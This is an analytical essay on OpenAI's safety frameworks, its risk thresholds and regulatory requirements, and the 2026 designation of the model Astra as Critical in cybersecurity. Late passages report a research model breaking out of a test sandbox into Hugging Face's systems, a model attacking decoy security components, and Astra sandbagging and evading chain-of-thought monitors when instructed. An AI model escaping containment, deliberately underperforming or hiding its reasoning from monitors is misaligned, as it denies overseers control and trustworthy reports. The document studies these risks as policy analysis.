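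OpenAI uses the same phrase for models at Critical, where the safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the wording would suit any level of dangerous capability, and so doesn't specify what High in particular requires. This criticism is fair about how much assurance is required, but the framework gives more detail on the types of safeguard, including a fairly detailed list of security controls for High models.

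### The marginal-risk clause

A third reviewer might ask how much help the attackers could get from another company's model. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Before using the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also share information to show that OpenAI's safeguards remain stricter than the rival's.

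The clause has a sensible rationale. If anyone can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will mostly send attackers to the rival, while legitimate users put up with the refusals. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in its policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that assessing marginal risk is often appropriate because it shows how much a company's model increases risk. By GovAI's count, OpenAI is one of six companies whose safety frameworks mention comparing risk with that from competitors' models. The others are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

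The condition that relaxing the safeguards must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk can loosen as a rival's model becomes more dangerous, because the same added risk looks smaller beside a larger total. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has raised the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack to 1 in 100, and OpenAI's model adds 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards and its model adds 1 in 1,000, the total rises from 1.01% to 1.1%. OpenAI might reasonably regard that increase of about a tenth as small, but the risk from its own model has gone up tenfold. A fixed limit on added risk, such as 1 in 100,000 a year, would not loosen in this way. OpenAI could therefore keep the marginal-risk clause and still state a tolerance, by putting a number on "meaningfully".

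Stelling and colleagues' objection that such clauses tie a company's standard to its competitors' conduct applies only in part here. The clause can't make OpenAI the least careful developer, because OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival. But OpenAI can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and lower them again if a more reckless one appears. The condition about overall risk is meant to stop this before it causes harm, but OpenAI itself judges whether risk has increased too much, and how much is too much is undefined.

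*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless calls the clause good, because a company that wants to relax its safeguards has to say so publicly, and having an official way to do it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the post doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's.

Competitors can also affect the standard without OpenAI announcing a change. For every model above a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, whether or not OpenAI invokes the clause. If the group found mediocre safeguards sufficient because a rival's were worse, it might not regard this as a change in requirements, and OpenAI might then see nothing to acknowledge. Competitors have less effect on the capability thresholds. OpenAI measures High in biology against the tools available in 2021,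 so a rival's release can affect how strong the safeguards have to be but not the capability level at which they become necessary.

### What governments have asked for

Besides writing its own requirements, OpenAI has accepted outside ones as one of the 16 companies whose voluntary safety commitments the UK government announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

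This did not require the signatories to give a number, although it sounds like a promise to state a risk tolerance. A footnote allows them to define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The footnote therefore permits OpenAI's High and Critical capability thresholds.

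OpenAI's capability thresholds fit another part of the commitments less well. The companies agreed to develop and deploy models further only if they judge that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Safeguards reduce the risk from a model without making it less capable. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen has passed High with or without a filter, so its residual risk cannot literally be "below" High. To keep this promise, a company needs a threshold for risk as well as one for capability. OpenAI had something like this in 2023, when it scored models with their safeguards on. It was right to abandon that flawed method, but it replaced a measurable condition with "sufficiently minimize", which nobody can measure.

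*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early commentary on the summit, said that the 2023 version committed OpenAI to reducing risk to "acceptable levels" but that the measures for doing so were unclear.

The European Union's requirements are much more detailed. They are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reproduces in full as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers large-scale dangers such as biological attacks or loss of control, which it calls "systemic risks". A company that signs must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. It must then describe and justify how it decides whether the risk is acceptable,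 and may proceed only if it is.

The code lets a company estimate a risk as a percentage range and an amount of damage in euros, but the company can also call the risk "moderate", or combine "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The criteria for accepting a risk are similarly flexible. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and they can include estimates of risk but don't have to.

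FLI's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) paraphrases this as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". That makes the code sound stricter than it is, because the code requires measurable tiers but allows them to be defined by capability rather than by risk.

However, the code does require a company to give some argument connecting capability with risk, which OpenAI's critics find missing from the Preparedness Framework. The code's glossary defines a tier as corresponding to a certain level of risk, and a company must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also apply a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests understated what it can do, or attackers get around the safeguards. A company could meet all these requirements without stating a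 single probability.

The EU's AI Office is the main reader of that argument. Companies must give it the complete framework and, for each model, a report containing a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins. They may redact these documents only if national security law requires it. The public receives summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies may remove commercially sensitive information from them.

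California has the strictest requirements on publication but the loosest on how a company sets its limits. SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and clearly publish a safety framework, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists among the required contents how the developer "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk". A developer can meet this requirement by describing a qualitative method. The legislature's statement of intent, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), refers to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" but gives no figure either. The fines for breaking a published framework may even discourage developers from setting a numerical limit, because it would be easier to enforce than a vague one.

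### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI responded to these rules with the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which serves both as its safety framework for California and as the public summary of a document it prepared under the EU code. It uses more of the language of risk management than the Preparedness Framework does, including a section headed "Systemic risk acceptance determination".

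OpenAI first identifies the systemic risks, models how they could come about, and tests whether a covered model has reached a new tier. It then assesses the residual risk, considering "the scale and probability of harm" and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the residual risk is within acceptable levels, with "appropriate safety margins", OpenAI may deploy the model. It records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This last requirement is useful because staff must decide in advance what would change their minds.

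OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The Preparedness Framework has no counterpart to this statement. OpenAI does not publish the estimates in the document that contains the statement, and a few lines later it writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" using its risk tiers, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI's staff may therefore have calculated a probability, such as 1 in 10,000, or they may have placed a model in Tier 2 and called that an estimate. The EU code allows either, and a reader cannot tell which they did.

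For biological, chemical and cyber risks, the upper tiers are largely the old thresholds under new names. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats the definition of High, and Tier 3 repeats that of Critical. The two upper cyber tiers also follow High and Critical closely, although Tier 2 adds that the model gives substantial help to small organisations. OpenAI writes that its cyber tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", but the published descriptions contain no risk estimates.

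OpenAI has separate tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring. It describes these as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. It publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies can handle better by monitoring models in use than by testing them before release. That may be true, but the *Safety & Security Chapter* lists harmful manipulation among the risks for which a company must define tiers and may not substitute other criteria. The unpublished version may contain tiers for it.

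The newer framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, down to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own approach to the gravest risks, while the newer framework covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

The biological capability tiers stayed the same even though the bar for harm became much lower. This may be justified, because a novice who succeeds in making a known pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, so the same capability could be the right warning sign for both. But regulators who set numerical limits generally allow a smaller probability for a larger disaster, so a company that covers both kinds of event would need at least two probability limits. OpenAI uses "acceptable" for one and "sufficiently minimize" for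 the other.

OpenAI also defines "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" in terms of each other. If residual risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". In the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the changes needed to keep residual risks "at acceptable levels". So risk is acceptable when safeguards have sufficiently minimized it, which they have done when the remaining risk is acceptable. In their study of the industry's safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues write that companies often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, whether quantitative or qualitative. This criticism is accurate for OpenAI's use of "acceptable" but unfair for "severe", which OpenAI defines in deaths and dollars.

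The safety margins have the same weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) criticised OpenAI for treating its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities without adding a buffer for what better testing might reveal. The new framework partly addresses this. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a real precaution, and it burdens OpenAI with safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

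But it guards only against misjudging what a model can do. The EU code also calls for a margin in case safeguards fail, and OpenAI gives neither a size nor an example for that one. It is hard to see how it could give a size without a limit to measure the margin from. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, a tenfold margin would mean aiming for 1 in 100,000.

### Risks "within tolerance"

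If OpenAI has numerical limits, the most likely sign of them is the passage about risks "within tolerance" and "above tolerance" in its April 2025 transparency report, which the OECD publishes for the G7. The report does not include the limits, but other passages suggest that they have some practical use. OpenAI writes that it prioritizes problems found in testing partly by their "alignment with risk thresholds". It enters identified risks in a register, gives each one an accountable owner, and tracks it until it is resolved. It also mentions "risk scores" that may need continual checking. These practices are normal in a large company, and they make it likely that OpenAI has written down thresholds for some risks.

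There is another reason to doubt that these include the risk of a mass-casualty attack. The report describes the Preparedness Framework as using a scorecard that rates models by "post-mitigation risk", but that method comes from the 2023 version, which OpenAI replaced the day it filed the report. The passage about tolerances may also describe an older system, which would make it even weaker evidence of a limit on catastrophic risk.

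### How far these documents meet the objection

None of the outside rules requires OpenAI to publish a probability, so the company can comply with all of them without answering SaferAI's objection. Compliance does weaken one part of the objection, the claim that nobody outside OpenAI can check its standard. The AI Office is entitled to a detailed justification of why each covered model's risks are acceptable, so it may know far more than the public does. But OpenAI could write that justification in qualitative terms too, which would still leave "acceptable" undefined. People outside the Office cannot find out whether OpenAI has done this.

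In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI now says that it estimates the probability of a catastrophe from AI for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that it considers the result when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. This also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the probability is too uncertain to estimate and that a numerical limit would therefore be useless. If the estimates are numerical, OpenAI could publish a limit to compare them with. If they are words such as "unlikely", it could at least say which of them would lead it to stop a release.

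## Whether High and Critical are set too close to catastrophe

Even if OpenAI published a risk tolerance, the company could exceed it by noticing too late that a model had become dangerous. Critics of the Preparedness Framework therefore also argue that a company should act before a model reaches High or Critical, because a model at either level can already cause severe harm or come very close to it.

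### What a safety margin has to cover

A safety margin is the distance between the point that triggers action and the point at which risk becomes unacceptable. For an AI model, the margin has to be wide enough to cover errors in the tests, because attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did, and improvement between tests, which can be sudden. It also has to leave the company time to build safeguards once it knows it needs them.

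An invented example shows how these add up. Suppose a company scores its models' ability to help with an attack from 0 to 100, and the risk from an unprotected model becomes unacceptable at a true ability of 80. The tests may understate that ability by 8 points. Models gain 3 points a month and the company tests every two months, so a model just below the trigger at one test could be 6 points above it at the next. Building safeguards takes four months, in which models gain another 12 points. The company therefore has to act at a measured score of

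80 − 8 − 6 − 12 = 54

A trigger at 75 may be less cautious than it looks, because a model that scored 74 could already have a true ability of 82. If progress doubled from 3 to 6 points a month, the right trigger would fall to 36, so a fixed threshold gives less warning as progress speeds up.

The company doesn't need the last 12 points if it withholds the model until the safeguards are ready, as OpenAI promises to do at High. Slow work on safeguards then delays the release instead of endangering the public. But withholding a model doesn't stop thieves from copying it or the model from misbehaving inside the company, so protection against those dangers has to be ready by the time the model exists.

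OpenAI has become less specific about how often it will test. In 2023 it planned to test at every doubling of effective computing power, but Version 2 drops that plan. OpenAI now commits to testing before deployment, and at a suitable checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Those forecasts could easily miss a sudden gain in capability.

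### How much warning the thresholds give

OpenAI describes the danger associated with each threshold. For High in biology, this is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents. The threshold is therefore set at a point where the risk from a model without safeguards has already risen. OpenAI also writes that a model at High in cybersecurity could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk if the model could also work alone for long periods and get around OpenAI's monitoring.

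The dangers at Critical are much larger than at High. In cybersecurity, a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. In biology, OpenAI writes that spreading the ability to create a new agent of the worst class "could cause millions of deaths", and that society would have few defences.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) says that capability thresholds contain an implicit risk tolerance but do not replace estimates of risk. It cites a 2024 paper by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and his colleagues for the point. On this view, a company that halts development only at Critical tolerates everything short of a model that could help to kill millions.

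The figure of millions of deaths describes what could happen if the ability spread, and it would be unfair to infer that OpenAI accepts those deaths. OpenAI says it will stop development at Critical to prevent them. A Critical model that only a few employees could use, on an isolated computer, might add very little to the yearly probability of a pandemic. But the passage shows that the model could contribute to a disaster without becoming more capable, so preventing one would depend entirely on OpenAI's security and the conduct of its staff.

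OpenAI deliberately set one threshold early. It describes High in AI self-improvement as a sign that AI research "may be beginning to accelerate", and says that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. This provides a safety margin and is evidence against the claim that OpenAI sets all its thresholds just short of catastrophe. However, High in this category requires only security controls, and OpenAI does not say how much time it expects between High and Critical.

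### Critics who want lower thresholds

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has argued since the first version of the Preparedness Framework that its thresholds are too high. In his review of that version, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he complained that High and Critical often seemed "remarkably close" in ability or time. Under that version, a model could reach High in cybersecurity either by finding high-value weaknesses in well-protected targets or by carrying out a detailed attack plan it was given. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model able to do both would be almost at Critical.

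He also doubted that any small team of testers could find everything that internet users would find after a release. He was therefore mostly comfortable releasing a model that exactly reached the old "medium" grade, but not releasing one just because it had failed to reach High in internal tests.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz approved of the revised biological thresholds but thought the cybersecurity ones were essentially unchanged. OpenAI had, though, lowered the Critical cybersecurity threshold somewhat. The 2023 definition referred to attacks on "all software projects", and Mowshowitz had wanted "all" changed to a majority or a substantial percentage. Version 2 refers to "many" well-protected critical systems.

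For AI self-improvement, by contrast, OpenAI raised the Critical threshold. Under the 2023 definition, a model would have reached it by conducting AI research without human help, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's example of that pace is one generation of models every four weeks. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations, and probably four, would pass before OpenAI could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this test of pace the lagging indicator, and Mowshowitz had heard that it was only a secondary backstop. It is still a poor trigger, because the faster the progress, the further the models will have advanced by the time anyone is sure.

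His wider objection is that by the time a company stops at Critical, it has already built a Critical model. He wants it to stop when further development could plausibly produce one. OpenAI has accepted part of this. Version 2 requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross either threshold. But OpenAI ties the halt in development to the Critical threshold itself.

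Zach Stein-Perlman takes a more mixed view in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He considers the High threshold for self-improvement low enough, since models below it "aren't scary" in that respect. He worries more about cybersecurity, where High depends on whether a model can automate attacks. Models might make human hackers far more effective before reaching that point, and OpenAI would have no duty to respond. In biology, he finds it unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so nobody can judge how early the threshold is without knowing which one OpenAI uses.

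Stein-Perlman also offers a partial defence of late triggers. He thinks misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company runs a model on its own servers, because small incidents will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for many cyberattacks but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack might be a large one. OpenAI itself rejects this approach for biology, saying in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it is not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happens before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

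Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose setting thresholds, as a general rule, where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, so that companies act before the increase becomes "severe". By substantial they mean more than merely detectable, because treating any measurable effect as intolerable would discourage companies from looking for small effects. For models whose weights anyone can download, which the developer cannot recall, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert.

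They also discuss how to handle uncertain measurements. Suppose, to invent another example, that a model raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11, and the threshold is 10. The average is below the threshold, but the top of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues say a developer could compare either figure with the threshold, depending on the study's design, but should run a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold.

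OpenAI's thresholds do better by this standard in biology than in cybersecurity. The Berkeley group would act once a model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack with weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is fairly close to that. In cybersecurity, the group would act once a model has enough expertise to *assist* with new or highly sophisticated attacks. Because OpenAI emphasizes automation, its High threshold there could be well above the group's, which supports Stein-Perlman's concern.

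### Models just below High

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model just short of High needs no safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make this one of their main criticisms in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They analysed the framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easy or hard for people to do. They asked whether each passage demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action by OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

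They concluded that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models with medium capabilities for severe harm. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium grades because those grades had played no operational part in its work. They cite o1, which OpenAI released after grading it medium for biological and chemical threats and for persuasion. They recommend that OpenAI lower the level at which it must add safeguards.

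"Encourages" is too strong for this evidence. Every threshold leaves some models below it, and deleting a label that had no consequences does not push anyone to release them. By Mowshowitz's summary of the 2023 version, a medium grade in biology meant that a model gave experts meaningfully better help, not that it had a moderate chance of killing thousands of people. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Coggins and colleagues also cite press reports alleging that persuasive AI had contributed to numerous deaths. Those reports are relevant to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, but they are little evidence that High in biology is too high.

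A narrower version of the criticism still holds, because the framework imposes no duties below High and so has no intermediate step for a model that might be somewhat more dangerous than its scores suggest. But Coggins and colleagues studied only one document, not what OpenAI did in practice, and in biology OpenAI did more than the document required.

### The biological High designation of 2025

OpenAI's defence rests partly on having two thresholds. High requires safeguards once a model can help novices create known threats, long before a model can help an expert create a new one, so reaching High gives OpenAI advance warning of Critical. But OpenAI gets no such warning of the harm possible at High, where a model can already help a novice make a known pathogen. Such a pathogen could kill thousands of people, which OpenAI counts as severe harm, so High needs its own margin.

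OpenAI can create a safety margin by treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot rule this out, a practice it later cited as such a margin. The first use of this practice in biology, in the summer of 2025, shows how far it addresses the critics' concern.

On 18 June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It had already applied early versions of the High safeguards to current models such as o3, which it still placed below that threshold. Those deployments helped it improve its technical systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled suspicious cases. It had also built tests that ran regularly during training. The company admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

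Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted OpenAI's head of safety as saying that the company needed "near perfection" from those safeguards, with human monitors quickly identifying whatever the automated systems missed. He was right to set a high standard, because a threshold close to catastrophe makes safety depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, apparently the first such designation. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards as a precaution. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky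 Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies require.

This is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI waits until danger is certain. The company prepared safeguards in advance, tried them on less capable models, and did not use the lack of proof to justify releasing the new product without them. In this case it at least partly served each purpose of a safety margin, including allowing time to build safeguards, which the critics had most reason to worry about.

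The size of the margin is harder to determine because OpenAI published no estimate, with its decision, of how likely the model was to have reached High. "No definitive evidence" could mean that its staff saw a 5% chance or a 90% chance. Acting at 5% would have been very cautious, while acting at 90% would only have meant not waiting for conclusive proof.

The measurements behind the decision were uncertain too. In the system card, OpenAI repeated that its tests give only a lower bound and warned that its method of calculating confidence intervals can make them too narrow on small tests, especially when a model solves nearly all or nearly none of the problems. A developer that acted at the upper end of such an interval, one of the options that Raman and colleagues describe, might therefore still underestimate a model. Tests can also overestimate a model that can search the web, because it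 may look up answers.

The published policy does not oblige OpenAI to repeat the precaution. Version 2 says that the company takes uncertainty into account, but not that it will treat a model as crossing a threshold when in doubt. The Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "*has* treated" models this way, which describes past conduct. OpenAI did so again in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The precaution helps less at Critical, however, because OpenAI can have such doubts only about a model it has already built.

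### What a stated margin would settle

Nobody can judge whether High is set too high without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an unprotected model slightly below High in biology adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. If OpenAI will accept at most 1 in 1,000, the threshold is early enough, with a fivefold margin. If it will accept at most 1 in 100,000, it could release a model that exceeded its limit twentyfold without reaching the threshold. The critics who call the thresholds too high are also relying on a limit they don't state.

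OpenAI could answer several of the critics' questions without committing to a risk tolerance. It could say what share of novices a model must be able to help before it counts as High, and how likely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before OpenAI treats it as crossed. It could also publish its estimate of the time between High and Critical in each category, along with how long it needs to build the Critical safeguards. If it expected eighteen months between the two cybersecurity thresholds and needed a year for the safeguards, it could start building them when a model reached High. If it expected only six months, it would have to start well before then.

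## What the Critical threshold decided when Astra reached it in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached Critical. The High threshold had therefore given OpenAI about half a year's warning, but in that time OpenAI had not published the safeguards that a Critical model would need. The Preparedness Framework still had only a placeholder, which required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

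### From the first suspicion to the release

OpenAI reached its provisional conclusion about Astra on 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and published it the next day. It announced isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection against theft. It would also automatically monitor Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It had voluntarily told the US government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

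By then OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems because, in July, one of its research models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the breakout and Astra reaching the threshold as reasons for slowing down. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

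On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

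The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the examples OpenAI published cover only a few. OpenAI could have used the word "many" to argue that Astra was still at High, but it did not.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

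### What the threshold itself caused

OpenAI clearly paid a price that summer, but the Critical threshold explains only part of it:

| Measure | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Need for a safer training environment | Restarted on 28 August |
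| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | Hugging Face incident | In force by 18 August |
| Pause in Astra work below the new security standard | Astra's possible Critical ability | Many jobs still paused on 18 August |
| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical ability | In force from 7 August |

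In its September post, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause only to the Hugging Face incident. It would probably have stopped that training even without a Preparedness Framework. The measures it attributed to the threshold were narrower but still required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The incident is also evidence on whether the thresholds are too high. The model mainly responsible was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had placed Sol at High. Constantin, drawing on the account of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the monitors were not running on the research model because the company had underestimated it. Version 2 of the framework required safeguards against a model's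 own misbehaviour throughout development only for models at Critical.

OpenAI has since extended part of that protection down to about High, by monitoring the training and testing of models as capable as Sol. This partly meets the demand of critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz that companies act earlier. However, the damage in July fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the incident is weak evidence that High is close to catastrophe. It is better evidence that a model below Critical can do real damage before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same problem across the industry, and warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

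### Whether OpenAI kept to version 2

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by September 2026, when it judged Astra under the 2025 text. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI had announced a rewrite on 18 August, two weeks before the designation. But by the time of that announcement, it had already had almost sixteen months to make the update.

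The duty to halt development is stricter, and it is harder to say whether OpenAI met it. The company slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. It continued training and tests that met the new security requirements, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This was consistent with version 2 only if those requirements already amounted to a Critical standard, because the duty to halt lasts until OpenAI has specified such a standard, even if it has not finished building the safeguards.

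OpenAI did not say in any of its announcements that summer when it adopted a Critical standard. On 18 August it wrote that in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. On a charitable reading, it had specified most of the standard by 7 August, while repairing its systems, and so could apply it as soon as the Astra results came in. But in September it wrote that it had held back the larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security. This suggests it was still writing part of the standard in late August, when some Astra work was already under way.

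A defender of OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because on 7 August the company had only failed to rule Critical out. This may be correct, but it exposes a gap in the rule. A company that chooses when to designate a model Critical can wait until its safeguards are ready, and then the duty to halt never applies. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so it never publicly held a model that it called Critical but had not cleared. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the designation to avoid the duty, and it took many of the precautions early, but a future management could delay without breaking the rule. OpenAI could close the gap by making the duty begin as soon as it cannot rule Critical out.

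One reading of the episode is that the threshold worked as a trigger. A test result led OpenAI to warn the public within a day, interrupt work on its most valuable model, delay a product and restrict the ability that made the model dangerous. Without a written threshold, staff who wanted to slow down would have had to persuade colleagues who wanted to release.

On the second reading, OpenAI wrote the standard only once it needed to meet it. By August it had a model it wanted to sell and safeguards it could build in a few weeks, and a standard written in those conditions is likely to match the safeguards available. The first reading is right about whether OpenAI acted, and the second is right about how it decided it had done enough. Version 2 left that decision open, though a risk tolerance is supposed to constrain it.

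### The grounds for calling Astra safe enough

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In 2025 it had presented version 2 as setting stronger requirements for what that phrase meant, and Astra was the first Critical model it applied them to. It considered two ways a catastrophe could happen: misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model.

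OpenAI relied first on refusals to prevent misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, whereas Sol had refused 59%. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. As a backup, OpenAI uses classifiers (smaller automated systems that look for dangerous exchanges) and staff who trace and disrupt abusers.

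The share of requests that got past refusals thus fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold. Whether that is enough depends on how much more dangerous each success has become. If Astra's greater skill made a successful misuse ten times as damaging, to take an invented figure, the expected damage from requests that the model fails to refuse would go up:

10 × 8.5% / 41% ≈ 2.1

It would roughly double, even though the model had become much better at refusing. The classifiers could more than offset this increase, and the 8.5% is not the share of real attackers who would succeed. But an improvement on the last model does not show that the remaining risk is low.

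OpenAI tested for unauthorised action using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident. The test included decoys, parts of the surrounding security system that a model might attack instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions.

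These results are impressive, and they bear directly on the kind of failure that had just occurred. But a result of zero still leaves some doubt. If a model makes no attempt in 300 independent tests, for example, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. Astra's ordinary tasks are much less provocative than these tests, but customers will give it vastly more of them.

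The most awkward evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the release. OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It found that Astra controls this text better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, the monitors did not detect it. When told to carry out sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade them. OpenAI answers that Astra did these things because testers told it to, and that it is otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

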